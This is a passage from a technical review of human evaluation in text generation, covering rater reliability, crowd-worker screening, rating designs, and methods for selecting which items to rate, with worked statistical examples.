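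The comparison is also less clear because the experts in these collections compared language models with professional writers, while the business students compared one with average writers. A separate study of poetry suggests that the readers are the cause, since its lay readers preferred a language model's poems even to those of authors such as Shakespeare. To separate the effect of the readers from that of the writers, researchers would need lay readers and experts to score the same stories.

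## Whether the ratings can be trusted, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who test a metric against human scores treat those scores as correct, which can be a mistake. In SummEval, for example, crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with experts' scores. From 2020 on, several groups studied the scores themselves, looking at what researchers ask raters, how closely raters read, and whether a second round of rating gives the same result.

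### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed the 578 papers published at the main text generation conferences from 2000 to 2019. They found that 165 included a human evaluation. Counting each quality assessed in a paper as one evaluation, they found 478 evaluations, which used 204 different names for the qualities. They then grouped the qualities by what the raters had apparently judged, which reduced the number to 71.

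Papers also used the same name for different qualities. Their uses of "fluency" fell into 15 groups, with meanings that included correct grammar, ease of reading, resemblance to human writing, and mixtures of these. Someone who pools two sets of fluency scores to test a metric may therefore be combining ratings of different qualities.

Readers often can't check what raters judged, because the papers gave no definition of the quality for 279 of the 478 evaluations and no wording of the question for 311. For 98, they didn't name the quality at all. When nine of the researchers tried to work out what ten further papers had measured, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.12, and 0.25 among the five who agreed best. The figures of 71 and 15 are therefore rough, and another team would probably draw the groups differently. But a paper is a poor basis for comparing scores if nine specialists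 can't tell from it what its raters judged.

Howcroft and colleagues recommend that every paper state the name and definition of each quality rated, the exact question raters were asked and the full instructions. Researchers can now record these details in a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. The form shows how studies differ, but researchers still have to decide whether two definitions are close enough to justify combining the scores.

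### Raters who skim

A clear question doesn't help if the rater barely reads the text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed 780 untrained crowd workers five passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. Workers who saw a mix of human passages and passages by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, were right 57.9 per cent of the time. With GPT-3, its successor, accuracy fell to 49.9 per cent, no better than guessing.

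Workers who guessed the author at chance level may have found GPT-3's passages as good as the human ones, so their guesses do not show that they judge quality badly. Their reasons are more worrying. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47 per cent of the points concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25 per cent concerned content. Workers cited spelling mistakes as proof both of a human author and of a machine. Language models seldom make mistakes of form, so a rater who looks mainly for those is likely to miss invented facts.

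Clark's team then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new workers. Written advice raised accuracy to 52 per cent, pairs of human and machine passages to 53, and three practice passages with explained answers to 55. Only the practice passages raised accuracy significantly overall, and their effect was not significant within any single type of text. They also doubled the share of comments about content, to 50 per cent. Workers who received them were paid $1.75 each instead of $1.25.

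Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) studied quality ratings in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They first surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to evaluate stories, puns and similar texts. Of these, 14 didn't report the number of raters and 32 didn't report the qualifications they required.

Karpinska's team then copied the most common design. Three workers scored each of 200 short stories, written by amateurs on Reddit, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The team ran the task on three weekdays, starting in the same half-hour each time, with the same requirements but different workers. The table gives the average scores, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

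| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 (0.21) | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.98 (0.18) |
| Coherence | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 4.05 (0.13) |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.46 (0.26) |
| Likability | 3.37 (0.11) | 3.73 (−0.04) | 3.42 (0.07) |

On the second day, agreement was no better than chance. A researcher who rated a system's stories on one day and human stories on another could have concluded that the system wrote better than people.

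Many workers had not read the stories. The site's timer overstates the time spent on each story because workers open several tasks at once and finish them one after another. For one worker, it recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, but the gaps between submissions averaged 22 seconds, and half were 13 seconds or less. Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone whose typical time was under 40 seconds, which eliminated about 42 per cent of their ratings on average. Removing these workers raised the second day's coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33.

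The usual way to screen workers is to require a high approval rate. This hardly helps, because the people who post tasks rarely reject work. By one estimate, 95 per cent of workers have an approval rate of 98 per cent or more.

English teachers gave human-written stories higher scores than stories by GPT-2. Crowd workers did so only when they saw a human and a machine story for the same prompt together. When they rated the two kinds separately, the average scores were similar. The teachers also found the machine stories hard, reading them more slowly than the human ones and agreeing less about them.

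### Trying to repeat an evaluation

Karpinska's team could repeat its own experiment because it had all the materials, which outsiders usually lack. In the 2023 search described in the first section, Belz and colleagues judged only 13 per cent of papers suitable for repetition. The questions missing from papers in Howcroft's sample help to explain why. Without the original wording, a second team has to write its own questions, and a different result could come from the new wording. Even when repetition is possible, it can depend on the original researchers' goodwill, as the title of *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) indicates. That paper repeats a human evaluation of a program that finds translation errors.

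The 13 per cent figure measures how often a repeat is feasible, not how often it would give the same answer. Scores changed across the three weekdays even though the stories, instructions and researchers stayed the same, which suggests that full documentation is not enough to make results repeatable.

### Standard tasks and hidden test questions

One response is to evaluate everyone's systems in the same way. *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2022) presents a service to which developers upload their systems' outputs. GENIE sends a fixed random sample to crowd workers, using one form for each task, always on weekdays at 10 a.m. Pacific time. Rating 800 short outputs cost about $600, and 300 longer ones about $350. By late 2022, the service had ranked about 50 submissions from ten research groups.

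Each score has a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by *bootstrapping*. This means repeatedly drawing a new set of ratings at random from the collected ones, allowing repeats, and averaging each set. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of those averages. Three systems that summarised XSum articles scored 50.6, 48.7 and 47.5 out of 100, but their intervals of about three points on either side overlap, so the scores don't clearly rank the systems. Among German-to-English translation systems, the gap between the best system (75.7) and the smallest baseline (50.7) was far larger than the intervals of about two points.

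GENIE's confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which ratings it collected, but not for a bias that most workers share. If most workers reward polished style and overlook false statements, collecting more ratings narrows the interval around the wrong score.

GENIE also hides test questions among the tasks. In 5 per cent of tasks the worker sees the correct reference in place of an output, and in another 5 per cent the reference for a different item. A statistical model uses the answers to identify unreliable workers. In simulations it caught 15 per cent of them after one to four test questions, 77 per cent after five to 14, and all of them after 15 or more, without flagging any reliable workers. Someone who rates only 30 outputs sees about three test questions, so will usually go undetected.

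In an evaluation of translations from WMT's 2021 competition, Khashabi and colleagues used the test questions to remove five of 88 workers. In earlier trials, though, such workers had done up to half of the tasks. The questions are good at catching people who don't read, but less useful for telling whether a worker would notice that "close" has become "open" in an otherwise correct sentence.

### Recruiting raters who agree

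Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find good workers before the real task began. In the first step, 200 workers with approval rates of at least 99 per cent judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the article supported everything in the summary. The last document included an instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, which 62 workers missed. Only 26 passed the step, which allowed at most one answer that differed from the researchers'. Of these, 12 finished the second step, about an hour of further rating. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

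Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, scoring how much of the information in a summary also appeared in a reference, and how much of the reference appeared in the summary. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements. Using a statistical filter to drop doubtful workers afterwards raised the unscreened group's alpha to 0.38. Stricter settings raised it to 0.75 but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings.

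High agreement did not guarantee correct scores. On a sample of 50 questions, the recruited workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts. The 95 per cent interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to show that the workers agreed on wrong answers, and Zhang, Mille and their co-workers draw no conclusion from the result. The experts, with an alpha of 0.52, agreed with each other no more than the workers did. The study supports two-step recruitment as a cheap way to get consistent ratings, but does not establish whether experts would give the same ones.

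For WMT's 2025 evaluation, the organisers asked all annotators to rate the same set of translations in addition to their other work. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) calls these *control tasks* and cites evidence that they work better than ad hoc attention checks. A typical attention check shows only whether someone was reading, while control tasks also let the organisers see which annotators are unusually strict or rank the translations differently from the others.

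In the 14 language pairs that used ESA, the organisers also collected two separate ratings of every translation. They can treat the second set as if it came from a metric and measure how well it predicts the first, which gives a human baseline for real metrics. Collecting two ratings doubles the work, and the second ratings arrived too late for most of the 2025 analysis.

### More items or more ratings of each item

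A team with money for 300 ratings of a system could have 300 outputs rated once, or 100 outputs rated three times. Suppose it uses *n* items with *k* ratings each. Some items are easier for the system than others, and the *item variance* measures how much its quality varies between them. The *rater variance* measures how much ratings of the same output differ. If all these variations are independent,

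variance of the system's average = item variance / n + rater variance / (n × k)

With both variances equal to 1, the 300 ratings give:

| Design | Item part | Rater part | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 1 rating each | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | 0.082 |
| 150 items, 2 ratings each | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| 100 items, 3 ratings each | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 | 0.115 |

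The rater part depends only on the total number of ratings, so it is the same in every row. The item part grows as the number of items falls. Spreading a fixed number of ratings over as many items as possible is therefore always better for estimating a system's average. To match 300 items rated once, the team would need 200 items rated three times each, or twice as many ratings.

Khashabi and colleagues had three workers rate a system's answers to 360 science questions, and repeated this on three days. They then ran 500 simulations in which they kept only a third of the ratings, using either one rating of every answer or three ratings of a third of the answers. Single ratings gave visibly steadier averages, whether workers had two rating options or five.

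The advantage is smaller when two systems answer the same items, since a hard item lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels out of the comparison. The formula also fails if a few people do most of the rating. Suppose three raters share the work equally and their strictness has a variance of 0.25. This adds 0.25/3, or 0.083, to the variance of the average, which is twelve times the total in the table's first row, and adding more items will not reduce it. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 39 per cent of papers used between one and five evaluators.

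Something similar probably happened in Karpinska's experiment. Average likability differed by 0.36 between the first two days, whereas the standard error of that difference would have been about 0.06 if the 600 ratings on each day had been independent. In these experiments, a very few workers rated more than half of the stories, so a day's average depended heavily on who took the job. When each rater scores every system, as Freitag's translators did, a rater's strictness doesn't affect the comparison between systems, though it still affects the scores.

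Single ratings also make it impossible to calculate agreement between raters, so GENIE has to judge its workers by test questions. They are a weak basis for judging one output, too. If the rater variance is 1, a single score on a five-point scale is typically off by a whole point, while the average of three is off by about 0.6.

In item-level meta-evaluation, noise in human scores limits how well a metric can correlate with them. If the outputs' true quality and the noise in a single rating each have a variance of 1, a metric that measured true quality exactly would have a Pearson correlation of only √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 with single ratings and √(3/4) ≈ 0.87 with the average of three. Noisy ratings can therefore be part of the reason for a low item-level correlation.

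A mixed design avoids most of the loss of precision. The same 300 ratings could cover 240 items, with 30 rated three times to measure agreement and the other 210 rated once. The variance of the system's average would be about 0.0080, much closer to 0.0067 than to 0.0133.

### When both raters are right

Some differences between raters are mistakes and others are reasonable disagreements, but the rater variance in the formula counts them all as noise. A reader who gives "Cracked bridge will reopen to traffic" full marks for accuracy has made a mistake, and would probably correct it after rereading the story. But two careful readers can disagree about "Drivers lose damaged Mill Lane bridge from 1 May while crews mend it", with one giving it 5 because it is complete and the other giving it 3 because it is clumsy. Both scores are defensible, and better training would at most teach one reader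 to imitate the other.

Averages hide disagreement among raters. Four scores of 3 have the same average as 5, 5, 1 and 1, but everyone finds the first headline mediocre, while half the readers love the second. Screening raters can also hide disagreement. Zhang and Mille recruited only workers who gave nearly the same answers as the researchers. That is reasonable for spelling, but one of the six questions asked whether a summary had captured the most important information, and the team considers that question the most subjective.

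Having the same people score the same outputs again later is one way to tell whether they disagree because their standards differ or because they are careless, since only careless raters should depart from their own earlier scores. In Kocmi and colleagues' trial of ESA, raters were no closer to their own earlier scores than to each other's, which suggests that inconsistency caused much of the disagreement. Different standards seem to matter more in Marco and colleagues' study of story readers, where lay readers and experts seemed to value different features of a text.

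*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical method for comparisons between two outputs, A and B. For each pair, the method estimates the probability that A is better, that B is better, and that they are tied or the case is ambiguous. It also estimates how each rater tends to depart from these verdicts, for example by often calling a tie when A is better. LLM judges see each pair in both orders so that the method can estimate their preference for whichever output comes first.

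The method requires that raters be allowed to answer "tie". Suppose 100 people must choose between A and B, and 60 choose A. All of them may have a real preference, or 90 may see no difference while the other ten split six to four. Both situations can produce this result, so no later analysis can tell them apart. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, forced choices led the method to underestimate the probability of a tie by about 0.1. The error vanished when raters could report ties.

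Zhang, Meng and their colleagues also turned SummEval's scores into comparisons and tried to predict each rater's verdicts from the other raters' verdicts. A majority vote correctly predicted the crowd workers' verdicts 64.7 per cent of the time and the experts' 44.8 per cent. Crowd workers outnumber experts in SummEval, so the "majority opinion" is mostly theirs. Adding verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, raised *BayesJudge*'s accuracy on the experts from 43.7 to 65.3 per cent but lowered it on the crowd workers from 68.9 to 42.3 per cent. No method tested was best for both groups.

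*BayesJudge* tended to be less certain about comparisons on which human raters disagreed more. On a scale with a maximum of about 1.10, the raters' disagreement averaged 0.42 in the fifth of comparisons where *BayesJudge* was most certain and 0.84 in the fifth where it was least certain. An evaluator could use this uncertainty to pick out the pairs that deserve more ratings or a closer look.

However, the method can't be used to tell whether a disagreement is legitimate. It assumes that each pair has one set of probabilities for everybody and treats a rater's regular departures from them as bias, so a group of readers with different but consistent taste would look biased. SummEval is also an imperfect test, because at least some of its disagreement is error, as with the crowd's score for the manhole-cover summary.

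## Choosing which items to rate, 2018 to 2026

A team estimating a system's average quality should spread its ratings over as many items as possible. Few teams can pay to rate a whole test set, so they have to choose which items the raters will see, and most choose at random. Methods that use more information have done better, though usually by a small margin.

### Random samples and samples from groups

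A random sample favours no system or kind of text, so its errors above and below the true average cancel out over many draws. The errors also shrink as the sample grows. With 1,000 inputs whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of a random 100 is typically off by 1.9 points, and the average of a random 400 by 0.8. A method that aims to do better has to predict scores that nobody has collected yet, and bad predictions can make the sample worse than a random one.

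*Stratified sampling* makes the estimate of a system's average score depend less on chance. The researcher divides the inputs into groups and draws a random sample from each in proportion to its size. Suppose 600 inputs are news stories, on which a system averages 90, and 400 are chat messages, on which it averages 65. Its true average is 80. A random sample of 50 should contain about 30 news stories, but by chance it may contain 35, which would raise the estimate to 82.5. A stratified sample always contains 30. Researchers can group inputs by domain, length or any other property they know beforehand. Grouping would help little if the system did equally well on news and chat.

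Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, used the MQM ratings that Freitag's team had collected from professional translators. They grouped the translated segments either by document or by automatic metric scores, with about 80 segments in each metric-based group. For each pairing of rater and system (54 per language pair), they repeatedly sampled 5 to 50 per cent of the segments and measured how far the sample's average penalty was from the average over everything the rater had scored.

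| Sampling method | Error, English–German | Beat random choice | Error, Chinese–English | Beat random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | – | 0.290 | – |
| Grouped by document, in proportion to size | 0.158 | 76% | 0.250 | 92% |
| Grouped by metric score, in proportion to size | 0.157 | 77% | 0.246 | 91% |
| Grouped by document, with more from groups that seem varied | 0.213 | 33% | 0.356 | 27% |

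The "beat random choice" columns give the share of combinations in which a method had a lower average error than random choice over 100 draws. Proportional groups reduced the error by about 8 per cent for German and 14 or 15 per cent for Chinese. The improvement is hard to notice in a single sample because the error varies between draws by nearly as much as its average.

The gains are modest because the groups still mix good and bad translations. The metrics' correlations with the scores of single segments were only 0.28 to 0.41 for German and 0.43 to 0.47 for Chinese. Translation length had a correlation of only 0.22 for German but 0.44 for Chinese, about the same as the metrics, so grouping by length might also have helped for Chinese.

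### Giving more ratings to uncertain groups

The last row of the table shows the result of an idea that is optimal in theory. Ratings are most valuable in groups where the scores vary a lot, since one rating is enough for a group in which every output deserves the same score. If the team can afford *n* ratings in total, the best number for a group *g* of size N_g with standard deviation σ_g is therefore

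n_g = n · N_g σ_g / (sum of N σ over all groups)

Researchers don't know σ_g before they collect the scores. Saldías's team estimated it from the metrics, and the resulting samples were worse than random ones. Updating the estimates after each new rating didn't help.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how such estimates go wrong. The researchers used three datasets of human preferences between answers, plus human judgments of whether the cited source supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems. They hid the human verdicts and revealed only those that a sampling method selected, usually a quarter of them.

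Sorting answers into ten bins by automatic score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size reduced error. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7 to 62 per cent higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one question-answering system. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the automatic scores among the answers, so it must have come from the information in the scores.

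They then gave more ratings to the bins where the automatic judge seemed uncertain. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effects ranged from a 50 per cent reduction to a 72 per cent increase. For the system with the largest reduction, people had given every answer in the five lowest bins the same verdict, and the rule moved ratings away from those bins. For the system with the largest increase, the judge rated the answers in the top bin as almost certain to be supported by the sources, but people found that only 77 per cent were. The rule had cut that bin from 25 ratings to five, when more ratings there would have revealed the judge's mistake. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases.

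A team can instead pay for a small pilot round to see where human scores vary. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of their ratings on one. For all 19 systems, setting each bin's share of the ratings from the pilot gave larger errors than setting it from the automatic scores alone, because the pilot had only a few ratings per bin. Averaging the two sets of shares gave the best result for 17 of the 19 systems, but helped in only one of eight comparisons on the preference data.

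More accurate averages also don't guarantee a better ranking. With 250 ratings per system, favouring the uncertain bins made most systems' averages more accurate, but it identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2 per cent of trials, against 99.1 per cent for proportional sampling. With 100 ratings per system, the figures were 85.8 and 89.9 per cent. A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems, and a large error for one system near the top can put the wrong system first.

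Proportional groups are therefore the safe choice for estimating averages, provided there aren't too many of them. In one test with 100 ratings, ten bins for each of four task types made 40 groups, 30 of which received only two ratings each. Five bins per type gave a smaller error.

### Varied inputs and varied outputs

A researcher who only wants to know which system is better can choose inputs for that purpose. People usually advise making the sample diverse, but they use "diverse" for two different properties.

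Samples can differ in the variety of their inputs and in how much the systems' outputs differ for each input. A sample with a recipe, a court ruling and a football report covers more ground than one with three football reports. But ten systems may all translate "The council meets on Tuesday" in the same way, so rating all ten translations does not help show which system is best. A sample can cover many topics and still consist mostly of such sentences, while two sentences about the same bridge may each lead the systems to produce very different translations.

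Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, mostly look for differences among outputs. They treat the choice as a *knapsack problem*, named after a hiker who must decide what to pack under a weight limit. Each input *x* has a usefulness and a cost, and the team has a budget *B* of rating time. With z(x) = 1 for inputs that it picks and 0 for the others, the task is to

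maximise Σ z(x) · usefulness(x), subject to Σ z(x) · cost(x) ≤ B

If all inputs cost the same to rate, one can sort them by usefulness and take them from the top until the money runs out. If costs differ, two short inputs can be more useful together than one long one. For example, with one minute of rating time, two 30-second inputs with a usefulness of 5 each are better than one 60-second input with a usefulness of 8. Zouhar's team used a standard optimisation program to find good combinations.

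Adding up the usefulness of individual inputs ignores overlap, since the second of two nearly identical inputs contributes little. The researchers acknowledge this, but modeling variety among the inputs did not improve results in their preliminary tests, so they focused on measuring how useful each input is by itself.

### Five ways to score an input

The researchers compared five measures of usefulness, which they call *selectors*. Four of them use an automatic metric. Below, *k* is the number of systems, s_m(x) is the metric's score for system *m*'s output on input *x*, and s̄(x) is the average of these scores over the systems.

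| Selector | Usefulness of input x | Inputs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Metric average | −s̄(x) | Those on which systems do badly |
| Metric variance | (1/k) · Σ (s_m(x) − s̄(x))² | Those on which systems' scores differ |
| Metric consistency | Rank correlation between the systems' scores on x and their total scores on all inputs | Those that put the systems in their overall order |
| Output diversity | −(1/k²) · Σ similarity of two outputs, over all pairs | Those with dissimilar outputs |
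| Item response theory | a(x) · b(x) | Those that are hard and separate systems well |

Suppose the metric gives three systems 20, 20 and 20 on one input and 80, 60 and 40 on another. Selecting by metric average would favor the first input because it is harder, although it shows no difference between the systems. Selecting by metric variance would favor the second. But if the systems' overall order is the reverse of their order on the second input, that input has a consistency of −1, and selecting by consistency would avoid it as unrepresentative.

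*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where it helps examiners build short exams. It predicts the score of a system with ability θ on an input as

predicted score = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the input's difficulty, *c* is the highest expected score on it, and *a* is how sharply the input separates strong systems from weak ones. If b = 0 and c = 1, two systems with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 have predicted scores of 0.88 and 0.12 when a = 4, and 0.56 and 0.44 when a = 0.5. A computer finds the values of a, b, c and θ that best fit the metric's scores.

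Measuring output diversity requires a way to compare texts but no quality metric. In the made-up example below, three systems have translated four sentences. The similarity columns run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The last column gives the human scores out of 100, which the researcher doesn't have when choosing which items to rate.

| Input | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average similarity | Human scores (A / B / C) |
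|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The council meets on Tuesday." | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 95 / 95 / 95 |
| 2. "People on foot can still cross." | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 90 / 85 / 80 |
| 3. "Drivers lose the old bridge from May." | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| 4. "The repairs have hit a snag." | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 75 / 60 / 45 |

With money for two inputs, the researcher picks 3 and 4, whose outputs are the least similar. The formula in the first table also compares each output with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order. A system that translates word for word can mistranslate "lose" and "hit a snag", so here the systems differ in quality as well as wording. But three translations of a sentence can differ greatly and all be excellent, in which case the selector wastes the raters' time.

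### Checking the ranking with soft pairwise accuracy

To test a selector, researchers need a dataset in which people have already rated every input. They then check whether the selected inputs alone would have led to the same conclusions about the systems. A simple measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that the selected ratings and the full ratings put in the same order. In the example, inputs 3 and 4 rank A first, B second and C third, as the full set does. Inputs 1 and 2 give the same ranking, but they are much weaker evidence because B trails A by only 2.5 points on average.

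*Soft pairwise accuracy* takes the strength of the evidence into account by using a *p-value* for each pair of systems. This is the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues introduced the measure in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) to test how well a metric's comparisons of systems match those of human raters. Zouhar's team used it to compare the human ratings of a sample with those of the full set.

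A *permutation test* gives the p-value. A's leads over B on the four inputs are 0, 5, 20 and 15 points, a total of 40. If the systems were equally good, each lead would be equally likely to favor either one. That makes 16 possible combinations, and two of them give A a total lead of 40 or more, because reversing the lead of 0 doesn't change the total. So p = 2/16 = 0.125. Real test sets have too many combinations to list, so a computer tries 1,000 at random. A p-value near 0 means A is clearly better, one near 1 means B is, and one near 0.5 means the ratings don't show which is better.

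The measure compares the p-values p from the full set with the p-values q from the sample and averages the agreement over all pairs:

soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |p − q|)

On inputs 3 and 4, only one of the four combinations gives a total as large as A's actual lead, so q = 0.25 and the agreement is 1 − |0.125 − 0.25| = 0.875. On inputs 1 and 2, q = 0.5 and the agreement is 0.625. The other two pairs of systems have the same values, so the soft pairwise accuracy is 87.5 per cent for the selected inputs and 62.5 per cent for inputs 1 and 2. Plain pairwise accuracy would be 100 per cent for both samples.

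Thompson's team found that the soft version had further advantages when comparing metrics. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so plain pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values. On one set of translations from 2022, 21 metrics shared 11 values, and five tied exactly. The soft version gave all 21 different scores. Across six datasets it found 31 per cent more statistically significant differences between metrics, and it changed less when the researchers left out some systems. No one knows the true ranking of the metrics, so these results show that the measure is stable and sensitive, but not that it is correct. WMT made it the official system-level measure for its 2024 metrics competition, and Lavie and colleagues used it again in 2025.

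### How much the selectors saved

Zouhar's team tested the selectors on nine language pairs from WMT's 2023 evaluation, picking 5 to 50 per cent of the inputs and using MetricX-23, one of the best quality metrics at the time. They also tested them on SummEval's 100 articles, with an LLM judge as the metric. The "ratings needed" columns give the number of inputs a selector needed to match a random sample's soft pairwise accuracy, as a percentage of that sample's size.

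| Selector | Soft pairwise accuracy, WMT23 | Ratings needed, WMT23 | Ratings needed, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 91.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Metric average | 92.6% | 85.0% | 73.7% |
| Metric variance | 93.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Metric consistency | 93.4% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Output diversity | 93.0% | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Item response theory | 92.6% | 87.2% | 99.5% |

By selecting inputs with metric consistency, a team could learn as much about the ranking from about 200 inputs as from 280 random ones. This saving is relative to a random sample, so it doesn't mean that a team can drop 30 per cent of a full test set without losing information.

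A gain of less than two points of accuracy can save over a quarter of the ratings because accuracy rises slowly with sample size. For the same reason, the estimated saving is uncertain, and it varies a lot between datasets. On WMT's 2024 data for English to Chinese, random choice beat all five selectors. For English to Icelandic, random choice reached 95.8 per cent, compared with 92.2 for metric consistency. When the researchers had to select whole documents, random choice fell to 87.2 per cent, and the selectors did two to three points better.

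More elaborate methods didn't do clearly better. One groups the inputs by meaning into as many clusters as the budget allows, then takes the most central input of each. This is the most direct way to get varied inputs, and it reached 92.3 per cent, slightly better than random choice but below the best selectors. *Better than Random* (2024) proposes choosing further items as scores come in, and this method reached 91.2 per cent.

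The quality of the metric matters for the selectors that depend on one. Choosing items with BLEU or chrF, which match sequences of words and characters, worked no better than choosing at random, but BERTScore was good enough. Replacing the metric with human scores, which is possible only in a test, raised metric consistency to 96.2 per cent but didn't improve metric average or variance. Better metrics should therefore make metric consistency more useful. BLEU and chrF still work for measuring how similar two outputs are. Output diversity reached 92.9 per cent with BLEU and 92.1 per cent with chrF.

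### Difficult inputs cost more

Counting inputs also overstates the saving if the selected ones take longer to rate. In a set of translations with recorded times, some three-word inputs took under 10 seconds to rate, while some longer ones took over three minutes. Inputs with low metric scores tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.33). Selecting by metric average picks these inputs, so it can use fewer inputs and still require more rating time.

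Zouhar's team therefore estimated each input's rating time from its length and selected inputs within a total time limit. Accuracy rose for every method. Random choice improved most, from 91.6 to 93.9 per cent, which cut the selectors' lead to less than a point. The best selector, metric variance, reached 94.8 per cent. Much of the benefit thus came from rating many short inputs. The time estimates were rough, with a correlation of 0.24 to the actual times, and a sample of mostly short inputs gives little evidence of how systems handle long ones.

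### Selecting before the systems have run

Competition organisers often have to choose inputs before they know which systems will enter, so they have no outputs to compare. Zouhar's team tried two solutions.

In the first, they trained a neural network on WMT data up to 2022 to predict an input's usefulness from its text alone. Choosing inputs by predicted output diversity worked best on the 2023 data. It needed 78.7 per cent as many ratings as random choice, which was almost as good as using real outputs. Predicted metric consistency needed 90.1 per cent, and predicted metric average needed 106.9 per cent, worse than random choice. The network works only on texts that resemble its training data, and SummEval is too small to train one.

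The second solution is an *artificial crowd*, in which the organisers run a few systems they already have and select inputs based on the outputs. With a crowd of four, output diversity reached 92.6 per cent on the remaining systems, against 91.8 for random choice. This method requires no past ratings, but the organisers have to run the four systems on every candidate input.

### WMT's selection in 2025

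WMT used both kinds of selection in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues report that the organisers first looked for difficult texts, because systems had become so good that ordinary texts no longer separated them. A neural network predicted from each source paragraph how well systems would translate it. The organisers averaged these predictions over each document, kept the hardest documents and then removed garbled texts by hand. For speech, they collected about 2,700 videos per language, discarded 90 per cent of the clips after this step and then kept about a third of the rest.

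The organisers deliberately chose harder texts for news, speech and social media, but had too few literary texts to do the same for literature. The literary texts then received the highest scores, partly because of this selection. For English to Czech, for example, the best system scored 96 on literature and 87 to 90 on the other domains. Kocmi's team also suspects that raters who look for errors miss failures of style.

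After the systems had translated everything, the organisers selected segments again, this time by how much the translations differed. They computed the chrF similarity between each pair of systems' translations of a segment and sent raters only the half of the segments with the most varied translations. Raters scored these segments for all the selected systems, so no system gained an advantage from easier segments.

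Suppose a campaign has 500 inputs, 20 systems and two ratings of each output, at 55 seconds per rating:

500 × 20 × 2 × 55 s = 1,100,000 s ≈ 306 hours

Rating half the inputs would take 153 hours. In the 2025 evaluation, the average time under ESA ranged from 23 seconds per segment (English to Ukrainian) to 101 seconds (English to Italian), so rating all 500 inputs could take from 128 to about 560 hours. The half with varied translations may also take longer per segment than the half the organisers skip.

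The saving must be weighed against the loss of data. If the WMT23 average for output diversity applied here, 250 selected inputs would be about as useful as 326 random ones, well short of 500. That estimate may be too high, because the WMT23 figure comes from a selector that compared numerical representations of the outputs' meaning. In the same tests, the chrF version that WMT used beat random choice by only 0.5 points of accuracy, compared with 1.4 for the meaning-based selector. chrF was also one of the metrics that the organisers tested on the segments it had helped to select.

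### What a selected sample gets wrong

Choosing inputs for contrast distorts estimates of how good the systems are. In the four-sentence example, systems A, B and C average 85, 75 and 65 over all the inputs, but 77.5, 60 and 42.5 on the two selected ones. The ranking is still correct, but every score is too low and the gaps between neighbouring systems grow from 10 points to 17.5. An editor deciding whether system B is good enough to use would underestimate it.

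Zouhar's team measured this error on the WMT23 data. A system's score on the sample differed from its score on the full set by an average of 0.008 with random choice and between 0.028 and 0.055 with the five selectors, or three to seven times as much. The selectors also separated the systems into more significantly different groups, an average of 3.7 with metric consistency against 2.6 with random choice. Some of that gain may come from exaggerated gaps, as in the example, so a significant difference on selected inputs may be much smaller on ordinary ones.

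Stratified sampling avoids the problem because every input has a known chance of selection. If a researcher samples chat messages at twice their share of the test set, halving their weight in the average corrects for it. A selector that takes inputs from the top of a list gives the rest no chance of selection, so no weighting of the collected ratings can show how the systems did on them. A team that needs both a ranking and an unbiased average could spend part of its budget on a separate random sample.

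The order of the list also matters if some systems get more ratings than others, as under WMT's dynamic sampling. If the hardest inputs come first, a system that stops being rated early looks worse than it is. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend either a random order or the correction for item difficulty described earlier.

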